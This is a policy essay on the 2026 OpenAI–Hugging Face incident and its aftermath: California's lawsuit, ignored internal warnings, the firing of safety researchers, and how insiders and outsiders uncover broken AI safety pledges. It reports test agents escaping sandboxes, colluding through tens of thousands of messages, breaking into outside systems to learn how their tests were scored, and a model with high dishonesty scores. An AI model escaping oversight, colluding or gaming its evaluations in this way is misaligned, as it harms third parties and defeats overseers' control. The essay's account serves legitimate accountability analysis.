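- November 4: Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced staff concerns about security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.
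- November 16: Bonta sued OpenAI. His complaint made public that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Hugging Face, the victim, made the first disclosure. It had no access to OpenAI's tests and found the breach because the agents attacked its servers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If Hugging Face had been less alert, the lapse might have stayed hidden for much longer.

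Hugging Face could describe the damage to its own systems, where the agents gained access to five customer datasets, but it could not tell from its servers how OpenAI had monitored its tests or what OpenAI's managers had known. State officials knew no more in the first weeks. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, when the company had been testing it.

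In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. The last promise implies that the earlier monitoring fell short, but the report does not show whether anyone at the company had asked for more beforehand.

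### What METR could examine

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, METR urged AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to investigate, or at least to review the results. OpenAI then let three researchers in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, who was under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and METR took no payment for the work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

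The investigators established facts that neither the victim nor a reporter could have obtained. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had described an attempt to steal test answers and Hugging Face's own investigation had pointed the same way.

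METR, however, set out only to understand the models' behavior, and it concentrated on the week from July 7 to July 13. Its investigation could therefore reconstruct the attack in detail and still leave out what managers had decided in the spring. The Times later described the employees' exchanges with executives as previously unreported, so neither of the August reports had made them public.

OpenAI also had a say in what METR published. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. A commenter on the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board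 has after a plane crash.

The criticism is partly fair, because METR could vouch only for the material it saw. But six days of invited access seem to have produced more technical detail than months of legal demands by the state. Invited access also puts staff in a difficult position, because they have to help the visitors and guess how much they may share. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked on the investigation.

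### The warnings inside OpenAI

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) draws partly on emails its reporters saw, in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees, who spoke without authorization, said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards, though the emails could not prove this.

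This is better evidence than the press had in 2024 about the rushed testing of GPT-4o, when each side relied on its own recollection to argue whether a week of testing was enough. In 2026 reporters could read a specific warning that people with the power to act had been sent before the harm occurred, along with the reason for going ahead. If the employees described the tests accurately, OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring are hard to reconcile with its private answer to staff.

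The article, reprinted by Business Standard (2026), also reported that independent security researchers had recently found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed internal code and users' chat logs. The researchers said the company at first disregarded their findings. They needed no whistleblower law because they didn't work for OpenAI, but, as with the employees, the company alone decided whether to listen to them.

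Yang Liang's 2026 summary of the article on the Chinese news site DoNews reports more from staff, who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security thought OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, blamed both poor security and careless training, and said other AI companies were not much better.

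Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said that it had slowed some of its AI development. Executives had given the release schedule as their reason for not waiting, but the slowdown after a public disaster showed that the schedule could change.

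Hindsight could distort how these warnings look, because large companies receive many internal warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true. The concerns that Reuters dates back to 2022 may mean that OpenAI neglected security for years, or that its staff complained about security so often that executives found it hard to tell urgent warnings from routine ones. The two employees don't seem to have predicted an attack on another company. They warned that nobody was watching the tests properly, and a regulator could have checked that claim without having to predict an attack.

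### California's complaint

Bonta filed his suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations that OpenAI disputes and no court has yet tested.

Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. They also call misleading its claim that its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure "sandboxes", closed computing environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. The lawyers allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

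These assurances would have been hard to enforce as promises because they were vague. "Constant oversight" does not commit a company to any particular number of monitors, just as the White House commitments of 2023 set no minimum time for testing. Vague wording is less of a defense in a case about misleading the public, because the state can argue that ordinary readers would have taken the statements to mean that someone was watching, whatever the company privately meant.

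According to the complaint, OpenAI and outside parties later identified intrusions beyond the one at Hugging Face, into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. The complaint also describes a swarm of agents gaining administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

#### The number of incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, which would leave about two-thirds undisclosed.

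Neither number means much unless we know what counts as a loss of control. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden website and a swarm that broke into a health database might each count as one incident, and OpenAI may have published the 27 it thought most serious. Bonta's lawyers say they could not check, because the company refused to give details of every incident it knew about. They say OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms.

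Bonta used his legal powers to get a number from OpenAI that no journalist or outside evaluator had published, but the state says it did not get the records behind it. A subpoena works best when investigators know which document to ask for, and a company with good lawyers can respond to a broad request with very little for a long time.

#### What the state quotes from employees

To show that the danger is urgent, the lawyers quote current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is a judgement about the future of AI that people can reasonably dispute, and it doesn't help establish what OpenAI's monitoring was like before July. The two employees' emails would be much more useful in court, since the state's main argument is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". An email warning executives of the problem in advance,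 and a reply that puts the release date first, are directly relevant to that argument.

#### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which lets it act against interference with rights that a whole community shares. The alleged interference is the danger that OpenAI's tests pose to anyone with an internet-connected computer. According to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants the court to stop the practices, order the return of money that people and organizations lost, and impose a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

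California does not appear to be suing OpenAI directly for breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, and neither Smalley nor Xinhua mentions it as a ground for the suit. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies might support that argument if those policies were part of its published framework.

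The choice affects the penalty. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. At the older law's $2,500, counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would cost the two defendants $400,000 together. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people a statement misled, and the total could then be far larger. Under the older law, Bonta also would not have to prove anything about catastrophic risk, which would be difficult because the state's own emergency office had placed the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold.

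#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered through a spokesperson, who told CNBC that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". The spokesperson listed the company's technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organizations and stronger safeguards on its research systems. OpenAI said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office, but complained that the state was targeting it alone for a problem that all the large AI developers had encountered.

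OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out has some basis. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems left test environments and attacked other computers. But the Times found that OpenAI had the most incidents that a company had itself labelled as concerning, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. Incidents at other companies also don't settle whether OpenAI misled the public, which depends on what it told people about its own tests.

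OpenAI published much more than it had to, but it also decided which 27 incidents the public would hear about.

### What a report to the state in the spring could have changed

The two employees' warnings stayed inside OpenAI until after the harm. In April 2026, one of them could have reported the poor monitoring to Bonta's office instead of only writing to executives.

California law would probably have protected the report. Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, and Bonta now argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring broke a state law. In April the employee would have had to work out that argument alone or with a lawyer. Someone who thought the problem was bad practice but legal might never have considered going to a regulator. Reporting a danger under SB 53 would have been harder, because the law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. The employees eventually talked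 to a newspaper, which neither provision protects.

Bonta would have needed time to act. After Hugging Face's announcement, with the main facts public and other states pressing for answers, he took 11 weeks to serve a subpoena and four months to sue. On the same timetable, a report on April 15 would have led to a subpoena on June 30, a week before the period that METR examined, and a lawsuit in mid-August. He could have moved faster, as Alabama did when it issued its subpoena in August. But a confidential tip about weak monitoring, with no victim and no press coverage, would have had to compete with his other work for attention.

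California Attorney General Rob Bonta had one form of leverage over OpenAI that he lacked over its rivals. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing Politico, reports that one commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. In April, Bonta could have sent a short letter asking whether that committee knew about the employees' concerns, without having to prove that anyone was in danger.

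A letter like that might have been the most useful result of a report. As the Times describes it, the executives put the release date ahead of closer monitoring. If they had known that the state was asking about the tests, they would have seen less harm in a delay and more in a failure. Better monitoring might also have caught the earlier signs that OpenAI allegedly missed. None of this is certain, because the company could have sent a reassuring reply and carried on, and the Attorney General's office had little AI expertise with which to question it.

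If they were covered employees under SB 53, the employees could also have used the company's anonymous internal channel, an option the law had created in January. A report made there in April should have reached the board around the end of June. OpenAI had no similar duty to tell the board about emails sent to executives, so the warning could stop with the people who had received it.

The effect on events after the break-in is easier to judge. If Bonta had already had the emails, he would have known in July, ten weeks before the public, that executives had been warned, and he could have asked for specific records at once. OpenAI would have written its August report knowing that the state could compare it with the emails. Instead, he served his subpoena in September, the day after the Times article appeared, although the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation,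 Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) presents it as a step in an inquiry already under way.

An insider could also have helped with the part of the investigation that seems to have gone worst. OpenAI gave the state a total but withheld most of the details. An employee who had worked on the tests might have been able to list particular incidents, with dates and system names, so that investigators could demand the file on each one. State law keeps covered employees' reports out of public records, so someone may have done this without the public knowing. Even if someone did, Bonta's lawyers complained in November that they still lacked the full list.

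## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that their dismissal had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information and say working with outside safety organizations was part of the job. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". On the facts made public so far, though, none of the three had made the kind of report that whistleblower law protects.

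### The researchers and the reasons they were given

Much of their work concerned chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another program can read this "chain of thought" for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The method stops working if the written text no longer reflects what the model is doing. Before joining OpenAI, the three started a position paper with authors from across the industry. The paper called this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity.

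On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They also posted short individual accounts online, which Forlini (2026) summarized in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to study the break-in. He had also helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

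Balesni helped found Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, before he joined OpenAI. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to many outsiders. According to Koch and his co-authors, Balesni says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The three researchers say he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

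Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside evaluators. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

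### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has said little, and its position has stayed the same. On October 1 it told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The day after the open letter appeared, it wrote on X that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

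The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations, but it gave no examples. It also didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, which is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account of what he was told. An employer has some good reasons to be vague here, since describing the information might reveal it and anything the company says could be used against it in a lawsuit. But without examples, outsiders can't tell which rules the researchers allegedly broke.

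The researchers dispute that the rules were clear. They say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while it was under way. Both sides could be partly right, because a general ban on sharing confidential information can be clear without specifying how much a point of contact may tell an invited investigator.

### Personal phones and disappearing messages

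Three weeks after the dismissals, the Journal published a more detailed report. An Indian newspaper's summary of it, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), traces the investigation to a September article about a design for Astra that was said to improve the model's performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. In September, its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. California's Labor Code generally prohibits employers from demanding access to personal messages, but it makes an exception for requests relevant to a misconduct investigation.

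OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. The security team reportedly found that their Signal chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. Greenblatt was one of the three investigators OpenAI had let into its offices that summer, so some messages to him may have been ordinary cooperation with an inquiry the company had invited. But permission to discuss one incident would not cover sharing the design of an unreleased model.

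The disappearing messages prove little. Many people use the setting for privacy, especially security-minded people, though an employer can reasonably wonder why staff would discuss its work in a form that leaves no record. If the texts are gone, OpenAI can only infer what they contained, and the researchers can't produce what might have been their best evidence that the messages were harmless.

The three deny being the source of The Information's Astra article. They say they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer the suspicion about Greenblatt. The open letter came out before the Signal report and mentions neither phones nor Signal. In it, the three wrote only that they did not "believe" they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. A firmer denial, that they never shared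 confidential information with anyone outside the company, appears in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

OpenAI also had reasons to be strict that autumn. Weeks earlier, according to Free Press Journal, authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, and the press was criticizing the company for lax security. But the three researchers had also been inconvenient to the company. Hindustan Times' subtitle for the Journal's report, which it ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible "and to let outsiders look".

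### Questions from Congress

Casar had been pressing OpenAI since August 10, when he led dozens of members of Congress in asking for more information about the break-in. OpenAI replied on August 31, but Casar called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs he asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The reply also did not mention the two employees' warnings about poor monitoring, which The New York Times revealed four weeks later.

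On October 29 Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and a deadline of November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight is in place.

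The lawmakers wrote as if it were settled that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". OpenAI has never publicly given that reason, and Wang's account is quite different. But the lawmakers' question about other dismissals was a good one, because only the company can answer it.

No reply appears to have become public by early December. The signatories can't force one, since congressional subpoenas come from committees and Republicans control those in the House. None of the three researchers appears to have filed a legal claim, though they could have settled privately or could still sue.

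### Rules for working with evaluators

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The company does not appear to have published such rules. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce METR's access. OpenAI says it has not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

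The open letter says Altman publicly committed on September 12 to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Koch and his co-authors quote him as calling such access "a great idea", which is not quite a promise. They argue that OpenAI "promised to share information with evaluators" and then fired people for allegedly doing so. That overstates the contradiction, because a company can promise evaluators access without letting each employee decide what to share.

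Even evaluators with access to a company's offices and computers need employees to explain which logs matter and what is missing from them. The external auditors that large developers are supposed to hire by December 31 under the White House accord will need the same help. Until a company puts in writing what its staff may tell auditors, an employee who answers a question bears the risk of having misjudged what is allowed.

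### Whether California protects talks with an evaluator

California law almost certainly does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. In a post quoted in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, explained that state law protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organizations. Neither section 1102.5 of the Labor Code nor SB 53 lists outside evaluators among its permitted recipients. METR's researchers may have had OpenAI's permission to investigate, but they were not OpenAI employees or Korbak's superiors.

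Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. If he was authorized to do so, he broke no rule and OpenAI treated him unfairly, but an unfair dismissal is usually legal under at-will employment. Section 1102.5 protects reports made as part of an employee's job, but only if they go to the right recipient and concern a violation of law.

The conversations inside OpenAI come closer to meeting the test. Balesni discussed monitorability with board members and executives, and section 1102.5 covers reports to a superior. The difficulty is that the open letter on monitorability does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a law. It argues that models are becoming harder to monitor and that companies should stop making this worse. Releasing a less monitorable model is legal unless the company's own safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding, had ruled it out. An employee could instead report a danger under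 SB 53, but the danger would have to meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk.

Bullock thinks disclosures to private safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, and there is a good case for his view. Anyone can found a safety nonprofit, so if employees could lawfully give secrets to any group they trusted, neither companies nor governments worried about foreign espionage could control who learned how the models work.

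The case is weaker for evaluators that a company has chosen, admitted and bound to secrecy. Lawmakers could protect employees who truthfully answer such an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope of its work. A tester could then tell METR that the company never ran a promised test, without worrying that her employer would later call the conversation a leak. The likely drawback is that companies would agree to narrower investigations or admit fewer evaluators. Such a rule might have helped Korbak, depending on what he told METR. It would not cover a private chat about the design of another model.

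### If the information had gone to the Attorney General

Suppose Korbak had sent the same information to California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, whose office was already investigating OpenAI. Bonta is a permitted recipient under both laws, and a researcher who worked on monitoring would very probably be a covered employee under SB 53. Federal trade secret immunity would also apply if he was reporting a suspected violation.

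His report would still have to cover a subject that qualifies for protection. A technical description of Astra's design would not qualify by itself. A report that OpenAI was misleading the public about how well it monitored its models would qualify if he had reasonable cause to believe it, and Bonta alleged much the same in his November lawsuit. A report that OpenAI had departed from its published framework would also qualify.

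This would have changed his legal position a great deal. OpenAI could still have dismissed him over the Signal chats, but if he showed that his report to Bonta had contributed to the decision, the burden of proof would have shifted to the company. It would have had to explain in detail which rule he broke and how it had treated others who broke the same rule.

But the Attorney General could not have done what the researchers wanted from outsiders. Balesni was trying to negotiate an agreement between rival companies, and Korbak was helping investigators understand a new kind of incident. The law protects an accusation much better than the discussions that might lead to one. A researcher who wants a second opinion on whether a result is alarming will ask another researcher, and may not know until the end of the conversation whether there is anything to report.

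### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

An employee who has made a protected report still has to link that report to the dismissal, and managers who want to punish a whistleblower rarely write that down. The employee therefore usually tries to show that the official reason is a pretext that hides the real one. According to NPR, the three researchers have publicly made this accusation against OpenAI.

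The best evidence is often how the employer treated other people. The researchers say that OpenAI fired them for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. If colleagues also used disappearing messages with evaluators and kept their jobs, that would support this claim. A change in the employer's stated reason can also help. Korbak says his dismissal was about METR, while OpenAI avoids mentioning METR, and a judge might find the difference suspicious. The company could reply that METR was one part of a wider pattern. Korbak says he was told the reason verbally, so the two sides might first have to argue about what it was.

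The timing of the dismissals is limited evidence of why they happened. They came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord and one day after Bonta served his subpoena. They also came soon after the security team had looked at the researchers' phones, so the timing fits the company's account equally well. All three had worked on safety for years, so almost any date would have followed some concern they had raised.

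Wang's account is the easiest to check. Company records should show whether she had permission to see the executive's email, whether she asked IT to remove that permission, and how quickly she reported opening the message. If they confirm her account, the episode alone doesn't seem to justify firing her. OpenAI cited several violations, which suggests it had other reasons, but it hasn't specified them. She would probably need to sue to obtain the records, and if her contract requires private arbitration, the public might never see them.

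An employer can also have two motives for a dismissal. Safety researchers handle sensitive material every day, often under untested rules, so a company that examines one of them closely will probably find a violation. The violation may be real even if the company looked only because the person had become a nuisance. Someone who knows that an investigation is coming can also start describing an ordinary breach of confidentiality as an act of conscience. Outsiders usually can't tell these cases apart, and under the legal test a judge must decide whether the company would have dismissed the person even if they hadn't raised concerns.

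### Two earlier dismissals

"We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances," Wang wrote. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, accusing both of leaking confidential information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which summarizes The Information, the dismissals came amid a power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman.

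Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI cited his memo to the board about espionage when it fired him. Mowshowitz labeled this the story "according to Leopold", and OpenAI's side remains mostly unknown.

His case is the closest parallel to those of Korbak and Balesni, because it also involved an outside conversation that the employee considered normal. His retaliation claim would be stronger, though, since he had sent his superiors a written complaint and says they cited it. In 2024 that complaint probably had no protection, because weak security was not illegal. SB 53 now requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of its model weights, so an employee who wrote a memo showing that the company had ignored that part would be reporting a violation of the law.

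The other dismissal was in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to a summary of the Journal's report by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station. Because the company's reason doesn't involve information or safety, it is harder to link to her dissent, but it may be easier to test, since an accusation of discrimination normally comes with a complainant and witnesses. Even proof that the accusation was false would not establish retaliation, because managers might have honestly believed it. Opposing a lawful product is also not a protected disclosure.

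These cases do not clearly form a pattern. All of them involved people who worked on safety, and all of those people dispute the official reason except Izmailov, whose side is not on record. But the cases are spread over two and a half years at a large company, the reasons differ, and dismissals of safety staff attract far more press coverage than others. In each case, OpenAI gave the public a brief accusation without the evidence behind it, so outsiders could not tell whether the dismissal was justified.

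### The effect on colleagues

The three researchers say that their dismissal, and how OpenAI talked about it, made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang told employees still there that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". These are the only direct accounts of the effect, and they come from people who had just lost their jobs and want to change how OpenAI behaves. They may well be right, since they presumably still have friends at the company, but they did not say how many people they had heard from.

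No public survey has measured whether OpenAI's staff became more reluctant to speak after October 1. The closest thing to a baseline is *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on slowing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed, but signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling an evaluator about a skipped test. On November 4 Reuters reported on years of internal warnings about security at OpenAI, which suggests that some people kept talking, though its sources may have spoken before the dismissals or have already left.

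Any chilling effect was probably strongest on authorized cooperation with evaluators. Someone who leaks to a newspaper already knows they could lose their job. An employee assigned to help an evaluator might have assumed that the assignment protected them, and Korbak's dismissal gives them a reason to say less, send every answer through the legal department, or ask for other work. Outsiders would not see this happening, and the evaluator would get slower, less detailed answers and might not know what it had missed.

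## How often insiders are the ones who reveal a breach

Insiders were the first to reveal three of the thirteen broken, or allegedly broken, safety pledges in the table below. All three were among the table's six hidden breaches. Companies reported two of the other hidden breaches themselves, and the victim of an attack exposed one. Outsiders found every breach that left a public trace.

### Breaches that outsiders found

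Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it the most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. On April 9 Fortune reported that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published a six-page card a week later. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report, which seems to have appeared in late June.

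Google's best defense is that neither pledge appears to set a date, so it arguably kept its word even if it reported late. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, still accuses Google of breaking its commitments, in part because the first safety report came out almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing. On April 28 Google added a reference to external testers without naming them. Google DeepMind later told TIME that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model only after the public release. An insider could have revealed that in March, but it became public because the company eventually answered a reporter's question.

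In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust and asked it to define when a model counts as deployed. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 had been about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

xAI's missed deadline is less open to argument. In February 2025 the company published a draft safety framework consisting largely of placeholders, and set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, noticed when the date passed, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI (2025) dated its full framework August 20, more than three months late. In July it had also released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, although it had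 promised at the Seoul summit to disclose what its models could do, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody needed a source inside xAI to spot either lapse.

The new framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher of the Midas Project points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. It had also left itself room by describing the framework's thresholds as ones it "may utilize". Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

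In February 2026 the Midas Project made what may have been the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. OpenAI had just released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it was treating as the first to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

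OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

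The Midas Project built its case from OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI writes in the introduction to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it is "activating the associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, it acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. But outsiders could not check the main part of OpenAI's defense. The company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. If one of those experts had disagreed, only an insider could have told the public.

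Two other allegations from 2026 rest on similar inferences. On February 12 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, and then that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model before it was announced. That is plausible, but only someone at Google could confirm it.

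The other allegation appears in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It argues that the company's policy required it to explain within 30 days how some internally deployed models changed its published risk assessments. It also argues that giving Claude Mythos to a small set of customers may have counted as a public deployment, which would have made the explanation due immediately. Commenters disagreed about whether a handful of customers is "public".

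### Breaches that companies reported themselves

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and in October 2024 disclosed four shortfalls, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the evaluations in one subject were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

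No outsider could have detected a three-day delay, so the notice is an example of a company disclosing its own hidden breaches. The disclosure also had little downside for Anthropic. The company chose what to include, judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months.

Anthropic published a much more embarrassing report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated 133 million exchanges there. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic's policy allowed looser safeguards for trusted users if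 access controls and monitoring took their place. But many of the vendors screened people poorly and nobody was monitoring, so the gap looks like a breach of the policy as well as a technical fault.

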